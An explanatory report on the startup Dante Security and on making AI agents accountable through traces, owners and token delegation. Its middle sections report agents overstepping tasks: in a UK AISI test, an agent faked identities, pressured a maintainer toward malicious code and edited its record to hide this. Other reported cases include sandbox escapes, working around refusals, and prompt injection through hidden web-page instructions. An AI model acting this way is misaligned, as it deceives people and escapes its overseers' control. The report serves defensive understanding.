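# Dante Security: its 2026 launch and its tools for making AI agents accountable

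## What is Dante Security, and what did it announce?

Dante Security is a cybersecurity company with offices in Tel Aviv and New York. It sells software that helps companies keep track of their AI agents. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to take actions such as sending mail or changing records. Dante says its software finds the agents inside a company, reconstructs what each one did and on what instructions, and assigns each one to a named employee who is answerable for it.

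Dante Security launched publicly on 24 November 2026 and announced $10 million in seed funding. A seed round is a startup's first substantial sale of shares to investors, usually to pay for building the product and finding the first buyers. The venture capital firm NFX led the round, and Alpha Drive, Inovia and other private investors joined it. Dina (2026) covered the launch for the technology news site The Next Web in *Dante Security exits stealth with $10M to make AI agents accountable*. "Stealth" is startup slang for the period when a young company works without publicity, often to build and test something before competitors learn of it.

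Dante was less than a year old when it came out of stealth. It says its first paying customers are already coming on board, which could mean two customers or twenty, and could include customers who have signed contracts but not yet paid.

### The founders

Moshe Lipsker, Gabi Beyo and Shai Feinberg founded the company, and Lipsker is its chief executive. The fullest account of their careers is *Former Imperva executives raise $10 million Seed to secure AI agents* (Orbach, 2026), published in CTech, the English-language technology site of the Israeli newspaper Calcalist. Lipsker was general manager of the Israeli operations of Imperva, an established security firm, and headed its research and development worldwide. Beyo was a development manager in Imperva's innovation department. Feinberg is a serial entrepreneur. He and Lipsker met during their military service in the Golani Reconnaissance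 Unit, and Lipsker is still a colonel in the reserves.

Imperva sold security products for applications and data. They included a web application firewall, which analyses traffic to a web application and blocks attacks, and a product that gives a company a better view of its data so that it can prevent breaches. The investment firm Thoma Bravo sold Imperva to the French technology and defence group Thales in a deal valued at about $3.6 billion, according to Security Journal Americas' *Thales completes multi-billion dollar acquisition of Imperva*. Thales (2023) announced on 4 December 2023 that the deal was complete and planned to start integrating Imperva the following January. Lipsker stayed until Imperva became part of Thales. His and Beyo's experience makes it more likely that Dante can build a security product and sell it to large companies, but it isn't evidence of how well this product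 works.

### Agents, credentials and logs

An agent works in a loop. A person gives it a task in ordinary language. The language model receives the task and a list of available tools, such as a mail program, a web browser and an accounting system, and outputs a request to use one of them. The software around the model, which engineers call a harness, carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which outputs the next request. The loop runs until the model's output marks the task as finished or something interrupts it. Because no programmer sets the order of the steps in advance, agents are useful for untidy office work but hard to predict.

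OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, compares three ways of processing an invoice. An employee checks the invoice against the purchase order and the supplier's record, notices anything odd and decides whether to ask someone. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops when an invoice doesn't fit them. An agent can interpret the invoice and related correspondence, choose which of its tools to use, and continue when some information is missing.

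An agent can cause trouble by continuing a task beyond what it was assigned to do. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that detects that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The supplier may be approved and the sum may be within the limit, but renewing means signing a contract with legal consequences, which nobody assigned the agent to do. In OpenAI's comparison, an employee recognises the new commitment and refers it to someone more senior, while conventional software stops because it has no rule for the case. The agent may infer that the renewal helps with its task and attempt the payment.

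To do any of this, an agent needs credentials. A credential is whatever a person or program presents to gain access to a system, such as a password, a key, or an access token. An access token is a string that a login system issues to let a program use certain permissions for a limited time. A valid credential gets its holder into the accounting system but does not establish what the holder was supposed to do there. OpenAI bases much of its advice on this difference between having access and being supposed to take a particular action.

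Dante bases its sales argument on the same gap. It argues that agents act with the valid credentials of real employees, so a risky action looks like an approved one and existing security tools let it pass. This is too strong as a general claim. OpenAI advises companies to give each agent an identity separate from any employee's, issue short-lived credentials that cover only the current task, and require fresh approval for sensitive actions. A company that did all this would stop some of the actions Dante describes without buying its product. The argument is strongest when an agent borrows an employee's login and keeps it.

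To find out afterwards what happened, a company relies first on its logs. A log is a system's stored list of events, usually with the time, account and action for each. For example, an accounting log might record that at 10:42 an employee's account changed a supplier's bank details. The entry normally has no field for why the change was made or whether a person or a program was using the account.

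### An invented example: Maya and the supplier's bank details

Suppose Maya, who pays suppliers for a furniture company, has more invoices than she has time for. One morning, without asking the security team, she takes ten minutes to connect an AI agent to her work email and her accounting system login and ask it to get the week's invoices ready for payment.

The agent works through Maya's mailbox and finds a message, apparently from a timber supplier, that mentions a new bank account. It passes the job of updating supplier records, along with the access it has through her login, to a second agent that another department set up some months ago. The second agent replaces the supplier's old bank details with the new ones, so the next payment will go to the new account.

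The supplier may really have changed banks, a fraudster may have written the message, or the agent may have misread an honest one. In each case, the accounting log shows the same entry, that Maya's account changed the bank details at 10:42. Maya may not know about the change and may never have heard of the second agent.

The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for, here Maya and, ultimately, her employer. The delegation chain is the sequence from the principal through one or more agents and tools to the final action. In this case it runs from Maya to the first agent, then to the second agent, and then to the supplier's record.

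The worst possible outcome depends on how far the chain runs before it needs an independent decision. OpenAI suggests that companies work out the most consequential result each agent can bring about before someone or something else has to approve. If the furniture company requires a second employee to confirm every change of bank details, the worst result at this step is a bad proposal awaiting review. Without that rule, the agents can divert every later payment meant for the timber supplier until somebody notices, which may well not happen until the supplier asks why it has not been paid.

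### The four jobs Dante claims for its product

Dina lists the platform's functions in the order it performs them. First it finds the agents running across a company's systems, including those that the people who oversee security or spending never approved, usually called shadow agents. Maya's first agent is one of these. The second may have had approval when the other department set it up, but that approval is unlikely to have covered changing bank details at the request of a program that nobody in security had heard of.

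People who do not sell such software also worry about unapproved agents. Eli Hakimov, chief information security officer of the biotechnology company Immunai, called them his biggest fear in CTech's *This is a shadow workforce, autonomous, fast, and invisible*. He said employees connect AI tools to company data without telling security, and each connection adds a new identity with real permissions that no one is watching. His worry carries some weight because he is closer to a buyer of such tools than a seller, but he offers it as an opinion and gives no figures.

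The second job is tracing. Dante says its platform establishes what instructions each agent received, what actions it took, and which systems and data it reached. A trace is a set of linked records that show one task from the instruction to its effects. For Maya's morning, it would have to join her original request, the message about the new bank account, the handover between the agents and the edit in the accounting system, which may well be recorded in four different places. OpenAI also sees a need for such records. It asks companies for audit evidence that connects the person who started the work to the running agent, the task, the action and the result, so that an executive can learn under whose authority the agent acted. The only evidence that Dante's software can produce complete traces is the company's own statement.

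Third, every agent gets a named human owner. Maya is the obvious owner of her first agent, but the owner of the second is less clear. Candidates include the colleague who set it up, that colleague's manager, and Maya, whose access it was using at the time. Dina does not explain how the platform picks an owner or whether the employee has to agree.

The fourth job is controlling who sees which agents. Employees and executives can see their own, while the security team watches all of them and sets the rules. If this works as described, Maya could open a page and see that her request had started a second agent, which she couldn't learn from an ordinary log. But "rules" is vague. A rule might block a change of bank details until a person approves it, or it might only alert the security team after the change has gone through, in which case a company like Maya's employer could lose the whole payment.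 Orbach calls the product a platform for monitoring agents' activity, which fits alerts better than blocking. At least one rival, the startup Bay, advertises blocking outright, according to CTech's *Full list of Israeli high-tech funding rounds in 2026* (2026).

"Security has spent decades deciding who gets the keys," Lipsker told the press, and he argues that accountability is what will make it safe for companies to adopt AI on a large scale. His description of the industry is fair, since it has put much of its effort into passwords, permissions and logins. His claim about accountability is a prediction, and he has a product to sell. A named owner and a good trace help a company work out what happened and whom to contact. They make an agent safer only if somebody uses them in time, or if the owner takes more care because she is named as responsible.

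### What Dante has not made public

Public knowledge of the launch comes mainly from two news reports, by Dina and by Orbach. Both appeared at 13:00 GMT on 24 November, and both list the investors in the same order, ending with "other private investors". Dante probably sent journalists an announcement with an agreed publication time, which is ordinary practice for a funding round, so the agreement between the reports adds little confirmation. The amount, the lead investor and the founders' careers are more likely to be reliable, because a company has little reason to invent such facts and others could easily contradict them. The description of what the software can do has less support. Dina quotes only Lipsker and mentions only one test, an experiment that Dante ran itself on agents from four AI developers.

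No press release, investor's statement or technical description of the product appears to have surfaced by early December 2026. Dante's valuation, prices and customers' names are also missing. Without the valuation, the size of the round is a poor guide to how highly NFX rates Dante, because $10 million would buy a quarter of a company worth $40 million after the investment but only a tenth of one worth $100 million. It is also unclear whether Dante charges by the agent, by the employee or in some other way, and outsiders have no named customers to ask how many agents the software found or missed.

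Of the missing details, the technical design matters most for judging the four claims. Software of this kind could read other systems' existing logs, sit between the agents and their tools to inspect each request, or run on employees' own computers. Each arrangement would miss different activity. For example, a product that relied only on the accounting log would have just one line for Maya's morning, with her name on it.

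## How often do AI agents do what they should not, and what did Dante's test show?

The new bank details could have got into the timber supplier's record in several ways, and Maya's employer would have to fix each one differently. Maya's instruction may have been careless, because she asked the agent to get the invoices ready for payment without saying whether it could edit supplier records. Or the instruction may have been clear enough and the agent went beyond it on its own initiative, like the invoice agent in OpenAI's example that tries to renew a subscription. Or a fraudster may have written the email about the new account, and the agent treated it as though it carried Maya's authority. Security researchers call this prompt injection, which happens when an agent wrongly treats text it reads, such as an email or a web page, as an instruction or permission.

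These causes can combine, since a vague instruction leaves an agent more room to overreach. Nearly all the published rates come from tests, and testers usually pick hard cases. The rates are useful for comparing models and safeguards but a poor guide to how often an agent will misbehave in an ordinary office.

### Ambiguous instructions in office work

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on the new model's safety tests, describes a test fairly close to Maya's situation. OpenAI tested its models in realistic applications for email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales. The instructions were ambiguous, the permissions were complicated, and some resources were easy to mix up, but every task could be completed safely.

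OpenAI measured each model with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions for when the model must stop and get the user's approval, such as before a purchase. Users get the policy by default. The table compares GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
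| Any unintended harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The rate for unauthorised transactions is higher than the overall rate, presumably because OpenAI counted them only in tasks where the model could spend money. The confirmation policy prevented about four in five of these transactions for Sol. It made much less difference to Astra, which made fewer mistakes without it, and it did not reduce Astra's data leaks. Such a policy causes a company little trouble beyond some interruptions, and it can stop a payment before the money leaves, whereas a trace usually helps afterwards.

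OpenAI designed these tasks to expose misbehaviour, so a company can't estimate its own number of incidents by applying Astra's 3% to the tasks it runs. OpenAI also simulated Astra's behaviour on tasks closer to ordinary work, using more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about 53% fewer flags than Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour, and OpenAI describes the overall prevalence as very low. Astra still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval, or gave an automated process broader permissions than the job required.

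AI agents can expose sensitive information even when a request is harmless, but much of the earlier research on leaks focused on attacks, as Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) point out. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea therefore tested agents without an attacker, on 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer support.

### Agents that went beyond their task

One of the best-documented cases of agents exceeding a task took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, it gave seven models a cybersecurity exercise in which an agent had to find its way through a simulated network, for example to protected data. AISI left the internet connection open so that the agents could download tools, and it switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents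 took 19 actions against real people and organisations on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs.

The most serious ones came from an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5, which tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone, but deception was one of the ways it found to try to solve the exercise.

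The maintainer refused the code, and AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and it stopped every run within about an hour. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. General security monitoring raised the alarm, since AISI had no system built to watch the agents as they worked. The delay is probably the episode's best argument for products like Dante's, because an organisation whose job is testing dangerous models didn't notice the activity for up to three days. The episode also supports ordinary review, since a person without special software stopped the worst attempt by refusing to approve suspicious code.

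AISI blames the overreach partly on the difficulty of the exercise and on a faulty prompt that, in some runs, led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not succeed within the rules. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overreached in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI also blames the lack of an instruction to leave real people alone, which it had not previously thought necessary.

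In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* (Kobie, 2026) reports that both companies put much of the blame for incidents in their own testing on operational mistakes that gave agents internet access, and on tasks so difficult that the agents "cheated".

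The rate in AISI's exercise varied widely by model. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, a count that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) repeats. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44 runs combined. The 21% may overstate how often Mythos 5 would overstep unaided, because some of the nine runs may have followed from an earlier one. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agent understood that its actions were real.

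Anthropic has searched much more widely for severe cases. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts from its testing and training. A filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

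Finding four incidents in 481 million transcripts is decent evidence that severe break-ins were rare in Anthropic's own work, though one of the company's models did the reviewing. The rate isn't four in 481 million, because most of those transcripts showed no sign of a connection that an agent could have used to break into anything. The search also didn't cover customers' offices. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed one of the four incidents because it left out a set of transcripts that turned out to have internet access. A company that doesn't know what each of its agents is connected to could make the same mistake.

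### Obstacles and weakened sandboxes

Most overreach is less dramatic than an attack on an open-source project. An agent is blocked and tries another way. OpenAI tested this by starting its models in the middle of an office task, just after a message had denied them access or warned them off. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The stakes were mostly low, and OpenAI had turned off the surrounding controls, many of which would plausibly have stopped the attempts.

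In another OpenAI test, a second model reviewed a proposed action and refused it. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying something very similar, and Astra never did. OpenAI built both tests after it finished training Astra, so it could not have trained Astra on them. OpenAI warns that a zero in one test doesn't show that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere.

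Anthropic tests for something closer to Dante's concern, which is agents using access that nobody meant them to have. Developers often run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks the agents can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives Claude models routine tasks in a sandbox with a deliberate weakness, where something outside the sandbox would help to finish the task. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models.

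Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. These figures probably come from the Siren test too. If so, the gap between a few per cent and a fifth or more comes from what the testers counted, because an agent can look outside the sandbox without using what it finds there. For a company worried about stolen or borrowed logins, the use of a credential matters more.

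The fall from 39% to about 3% is large, but Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. An agent that behaves well when it appears to be in a test may behave less well in a real accounting system.

In the Siren scenarios, O’Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple precautions taken when deploying a model cut the rate of reaching outside the sandbox by up to 96%. Developers can tell the model what the sandbox is for and what the rules are, give it a way to report a weakness, and check its actions before they run. Like OpenAI's confirmation policy, these precautions come from the developer or whoever sets up the agent, so they would not help if an employee connected an agent in ten minutes without taking them.

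### How often prompt injection succeeds

Prompt injection is possible because the harness passes the model both the user's request and the contents of each email, file or web page the agent opens as text. The software can label which text came from the user and which from a stranger, and developers train models to treat the two differently, but training only makes a model likely to do so. An attacker therefore tries to write something that the model will take as an order, or as evidence that somebody with authority has already agreed.

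OpenAI tests its models with an automated attacker that plants malicious instructions in third-party material. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attempts, up from 96.23%. Attackers can try more than once, so the security firm Gray Swan measures how often at least one of several attempts succeeds. On its benchmark of 1,810 selected attacks, which covers coding, computer use and other tools, the estimated success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol.

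If every attempt had the same chance *p* of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With 15 attempts, a success rate of 8.5% corresponds to a chance of about 0.6% per attempt, and 27.0% to about 2.1%. In practice, some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so the average chance for a single attempt is probably somewhat higher than the formula gives. Even a low chance per attempt matters, because a fraudster can send Maya's agent fifteen emails with little more effort than one.

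Anthropic's models have done better on Gray Swan's test. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The two companies may not have used the same selection of attacks, so the 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% are only roughly comparable. In September 2026 Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on the external benchmark.

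Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios for browser agents. Those scenarios were not a random sample of what agents meet online, and even if they had been, no successful attacks in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. Attackers also change their methods once the old ones stop working. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that developers may never completely solve prompt injection.

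The instruction may also come from another agent, which is a concern in Maya's case because her request reached a second agent she had never heard of. OpenAI gave models a browsing task with no internet connection and left a simulated message board where they would find it. Messages on the board urged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions 52% of the time. Astra engaged in 27% and followed none of them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so Sol's 52% is closer to a worst case than an average. AISI saw similar behaviour outside a simulation, when its Mythos 5 agent attempted prompt injection by planting instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might pick them up.

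### Attacks on real websites

Criminals have already put such instructions on public web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. One site posed as documentation for programming software. It contained instructions, hidden from human visitors, for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and the money went to the attacker. The other site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to instruct agents to treat the site as genuine. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also documents real cases of web-based prompt injection.

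Zscaler then built an agent and sent it to the sites with 26 different language models in turn. The agent made the fraudulent payment with four of them, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. That is about 15% of the models tested, which doesn't mean that 15% of agents on the web would pay. The existence of the sites also doesn't show how many real agents they have tricked. Zscaler, like Dante, sells protection against such threats.

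Zscaler's test of the fake DeBank site is more informative because it included a comparison. Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the fake site as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real site. When Zscaler gave the models the real site to compare, none of them made the mistake. A company could give its agents a similar reference for its own suppliers, for instance by having them check bank details against a record that an email can't alter.

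### Dante's test

Dante's experiment also involved prompt injection through web pages. Dina reports that the company tested agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. Dante says it could get them to do tasks they would otherwise refuse, because they mistook faked web pages for genuine permission. It also says its platform afterwards determined what each agent had done, linked the events to "the person responsible" and identified whom to contact.

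The claim about the agents is believable. Zscaler found models from three of the same four developers that a fake page could mislead in one way or another, and Gray Swan's attackers still get through to strong models some of the time. But "could be steered" covers everything from one success in a thousand attempts to a success every time. Dina's account has none of the details that would settle where in that range Dante's result falls:

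- The versions of the models. Sol and Astra both come from OpenAI, yet attacks on Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded about three times as often against Sol. It also matters whether Dante tested finished products with their usual safeguards or connected the bare models to its own software.
- The number of trials, and how many different tasks and pages they covered. One success with each developer's agent would be enough to make Dante's statement true.
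- The success rate for each model. A buyer choosing between agents would want this more than the news that all four developers' agents can fail.
- A comparison condition. Dante would need to make the same request without the faked page, to establish that the agent really does refuse, and then with a genuine permission. An agent that rejects real and fake permission alike would resist the attack but be useless for work that needs approval.

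The claim about the platform has less evidence behind it, since no outsider is known to have tested the platform. Dante chose the agents, made the faked pages and ran the experiment, so it knew what had happened before its software reconstructed it. It may also have connected the platform to those agents in advance. In a customer's company, the software would first have to find an agent like Maya's and then work from whatever records existed.

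The phrase "the person responsible" is also ambiguous. In an attack through a faked page, the culprit is whoever made the page, while Dante's platform presumably named the employee whose agent acted on it. She may well be the right person to call, but whether she deserves any blame is a separate question.

To be convincing, a trial would need an independent tester. The tester could stage incidents in a working company's systems, mix in ordinary tasks where nothing went wrong, and keep the answers from Dante. The tester would then get an account of what had happened and whom to call from both the platform and an experienced analyst who had only the company's usual logs. For each, the tester could count the incidents explained correctly, the false alarms, and the hours taken.

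## Why do company records confuse an agent with the employee it works for?

Dante argues that an agent using an employee's login passes for the employee. That argument depends on how ordinary business software checks and records access, so we can test it without seeing Dante's product. We will use Maya's furniture company as the test case.

### From login to log entry

Maya starts her morning by typing her password and confirming the login on her phone. The company's login system then opens a session in her name.

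The login system then issues an access token for the accounting system. The token contains an identifier for Maya's account, a list of permissions and an expiry time. It also has a digital signature, which lets the accounting system verify where the token came from. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone who holds them can use. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that bearer tokens don't prove who is presenting them.

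The accounting system then receives a request to replace the timber supplier's bank details. It verifies the token and checks whether Maya's account has permission to edit supplier records. It does, because paying suppliers is her job. The system doesn't check who composed the request or why.

Finally, the accounting system makes the change and adds a line to its log, which might look like this:

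```
10:42  user=maya  action=update  record=supplier-2218  field=bank_details
```

Now suppose Maya's agent sends the same request with her token. The signature is valid, her account has permission, and the log records the same line. Someone reading the log later can't tell whether Maya or her agent entered the new account number. ynet Global's *An employee or AI?* (2026) describes the same problem with coding agents, which often use an employee's existing access. The log shows that the account changed some code but may not show whether the employee or the agent did it.

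Other records may hold a clue, depending on how Maya connected the agent.

| How the agent gets access | What the login system may record | Name in the accounting log |
|---|---|---|
| It works in a browser on Maya's laptop, where she has already logged in | Her usual login from her usual machine | Maya |
| Maya gives it her password | A login by Maya, perhaps from an unfamiliar machine | Maya |
| Maya gives it an API key, a code that lets programs use her account | The creation of the key, but often not its later use | Maya, or the key's label |
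| Maya clicks "allow" when the agent's app asks for access | Her approval and the app's name | Maya, and in some systems the app |

An agent on Maya's laptop is the hardest to tell apart from her. NIST says that this arrangement is common because it is convenient, and that it lets the agent impersonate the user with all her permissions. Clicking the "allow" button leaves the best evidence, because the login system has to identify the app it is giving access to. A careful investigator could compare the two systems' records and work out that an app was probably involved, but that takes time, and somebody first has to suspect that Maya didn't make the change herself.

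### Why security tools may raise no alarm

Many security tools look for stolen credentials. Google Cloud has reported that compromised identities play a part in roughly three-quarters of breaches, according to ynet Global. The usual signs of theft are a login from a country the employee has never visited, a burst of wrong passwords, or a password that has turned up in a leak. Other tools watch for forbidden access, such as a warehouse worker's account trying to open the payroll. Maya's agent may not trigger any of these alarms, because she did log in and her account is allowed to edit supplier records.

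Government agencies have also raised this concern. According to the trade site Enterprise Security Tech, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners describes compromised agents that approve payments or modify contracts while their actions look legitimate in audit logs.

Existing tools that compare an account's activity with its past pattern can still catch some borrowed logins. They can flag an agent that connects from a data centre because it runs on its vendor's servers, or one that edits 40 supplier records in a minute, faster than Maya could. But the alert would probably suggest a stolen account, and the security team might lock Maya out. Rig Security, another Tel Aviv startup, says its software can separate an agent's activity from the employee's and stop only the agent.

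*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, makes the same distinction as OpenAI between having valid access and having authority for a specific request. A company that records approvals separately could check whether a request lacked approval, regardless of whose name was in the log.

### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, illustrates it with a story from a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, a program that turns a programmer's code into a form the computer can run, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user who had no permission to change that file asked the compiler to save some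 output under the billing file's name. Because the compiler had permission, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

The compiler was the deputy. The company authorized it to write in the system directory, and the user authorized it to work on the user's own files. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to the billing file, but had no way to check whose authority it was using.

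A fraudster's email can put Maya's agent in the same position. The fraudster can't log in to the accounting system, but the agent can, so if it treats the email as an instruction, the fraudster can use Maya's permissions without stealing her password. Surapani and colleagues therefore class prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy problem. They argue that a system should decide whether to allow an action based on both the authority delegated to the agent and the origin of the content that prompted the action. The accounting system in Maya's case checked only the authority and had no information about the email.

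One agent can also mislead another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a study funded by the Australian government, describes an agent without permission asking an agent with permission to act for it. The second agent accepts the request as legitimate, partly because developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever is prompting them. Maya's case differs slightly because her invoice agent handed over her login along with the job. Her case would fit the study's description if the invoice agent could only read supplier records and the agent it called could edit them under its own account.

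Reid and colleagues recommend passing on narrower permissions at each handover and checking again, at every sensitive action, that the principal has authorized it. These checks can't all rely on asking a person. NIST warns that users who get too many requests learn to click "allow" by reflex, a habit some attackers already exploit to get past login confirmations on people's phones.

### An identity for each agent

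The usual remedy for borrowed credentials is to give each agent its own. NIST says each agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. Reid and colleagues give similar advice and say explicitly that agents should not use the credentials of whoever they act for.

The furniture company's security team could then switch off Maya's agent without locking her out. They could also give the agent fewer permissions than she has, for example by letting it read invoices and draft payments but not edit bank details. And a sudden change in the agent's activity would no longer be mixed up with Maya's own work.

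It is less obvious what should count as one agent, because an identifier could refer to a product, a version of it, or a single running copy. Suppose three employees each start the same invoice product on the same morning, and one copy changes the bank details. The company could not tell whose copy it was from the product's name in the log. Reid and colleagues therefore want identifiers that distinguish individual running copies, including any helper agents that an agent starts. The engineers who write login standards are still working on this question. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that they have not always been precise about whether an app's identifier means the software or one running copy of it.

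Flanagan, a consultant on digital identity, also raises a privacy concern. If an agent uses the same identifier across services, those services could combine their records and learn a lot about the person it works for, including what she was trying to do. Maya's employer has good reason to know that an agent works for her, but a supplier may only need to know that the agent is authorized to place an order.

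If the agent were given its own identity and that identity replaced Maya's, the log would show that an invoice agent changed the bank details, but not on whose behalf. The accounting system needs to record both the agent and Maya.

### How a token can carry both names

OAuth is the standard behind many "allow this app to access your account" buttons. It lets a person give an app limited access without handing over a password. With an extension called token exchange, published in 2020 as RFC 8693, a single token can identify both the person and the program.

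In Maya's case, the exchange would start with two tokens, one that represents her and one that represents her agent. The agent's software sends both to the company's login system and requests access to the accounting system. The login system checks whether this agent may act for Maya and which permissions it should get. If all is well, it issues a new token, whose main contents might look like this:

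```json
{
  "iss": "furniture-company-login",
  "aud": "accounting-system",
  "sub": "maya",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent-17" },
  "scope": "invoices:read payments:draft",
  "exp": 1796122200
}
```

The "sub" (subject) entry identifies the person the program is acting for, and "act" (actor) identifies the program making the request. The other entries give the issuer, the system that should accept the token, the permissions and the expiry time, here 10:50 UTC on 1 December 2026. An accounting system that stored both names could write "invoice-agent-17 for maya" in its log. It would also refuse to change bank details, because the permissions cover only reading invoices and drafting payments.

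The standard can represent a handover as well. If the invoice agent passes the job to the agent that updates supplier records, a further exchange can place one actor inside another:

```json
{
  "sub": "maya",
  "act": {
    "sub": "supplier-records-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent-17" }
  }
}
```

The outer actor is the agent making the current request, and the inner one came before it, so together they form a short delegation chain. Under RFC 8693, earlier actors are for information only, and a system must not use them to decide whether to grant access. The furniture company could therefore use the inner name to investigate the change afterwards but not, within the standard, to block every bank change that began with an invoice agent.

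Token exchange has other limits. The accounting system has to read and store the "act" entry as well as "sub", or its records will still name only Maya. The standard also allows "impersonation", in which the new token contains only the person's name, so a company can use token exchange and still have the problem. And the token has no entry for Maya's original request or for the email the agent read before it acted.

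Newer specifications fill some of the gaps. NIST lists Rich Authorization Requests, which can describe a permission in more detail than a word like "payments", and Transaction Tokens, which are meant to carry the context of a permission along a chain of people and programs so that the permission can shrink at each handover. It also recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires whoever presents a token to prove that they hold a matching secret key. This makes a stolen token much less useful, but it would not distinguish Maya from an agent on her laptop that can use her key.

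### How far the standards have got

NIST has been collecting views since February 2026, when *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. According to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's conference listing for a NIST talk on 10 November, the paper drew more than 600 formal responses and the project was still planned. NIST has also published blog posts, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). In September, it finalised guidelines for keeping tokens away from attackers (NIST, 2026). Those guidelines should help against theft, but Maya gave her agent access willingly.

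The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, has so far produced an official draft. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) propose good practice for agents based on existing standards and define no new protocol. They work for companies that would have to implement the idea, including Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and the identity firm Okta. By September, an IETF working group had adopted their document and replaced it with its own draft. The group has agreed to work on the text, which may change considerably before it becomes a standard, if it ever does.

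The IETF's OAuth group held a series of meetings in the autumn on whether some of OAuth's old assumptions still hold when software acts with less direct human involvement (Flanagan, 2026, *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*).

Work on tracing who delegated what to whom is at an earlier stage. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF for an exploratory meeting on agents that act for users across several services and organisations. The proposal's record shows that the IETF declined in July, but Flanagan reports that a session on the topic took place at the IETF's San Francisco meeting in November. The IETF usually holds exploratory sessions to find out whether there is enough agreement to start a working group, so a finished standard is probably years away.

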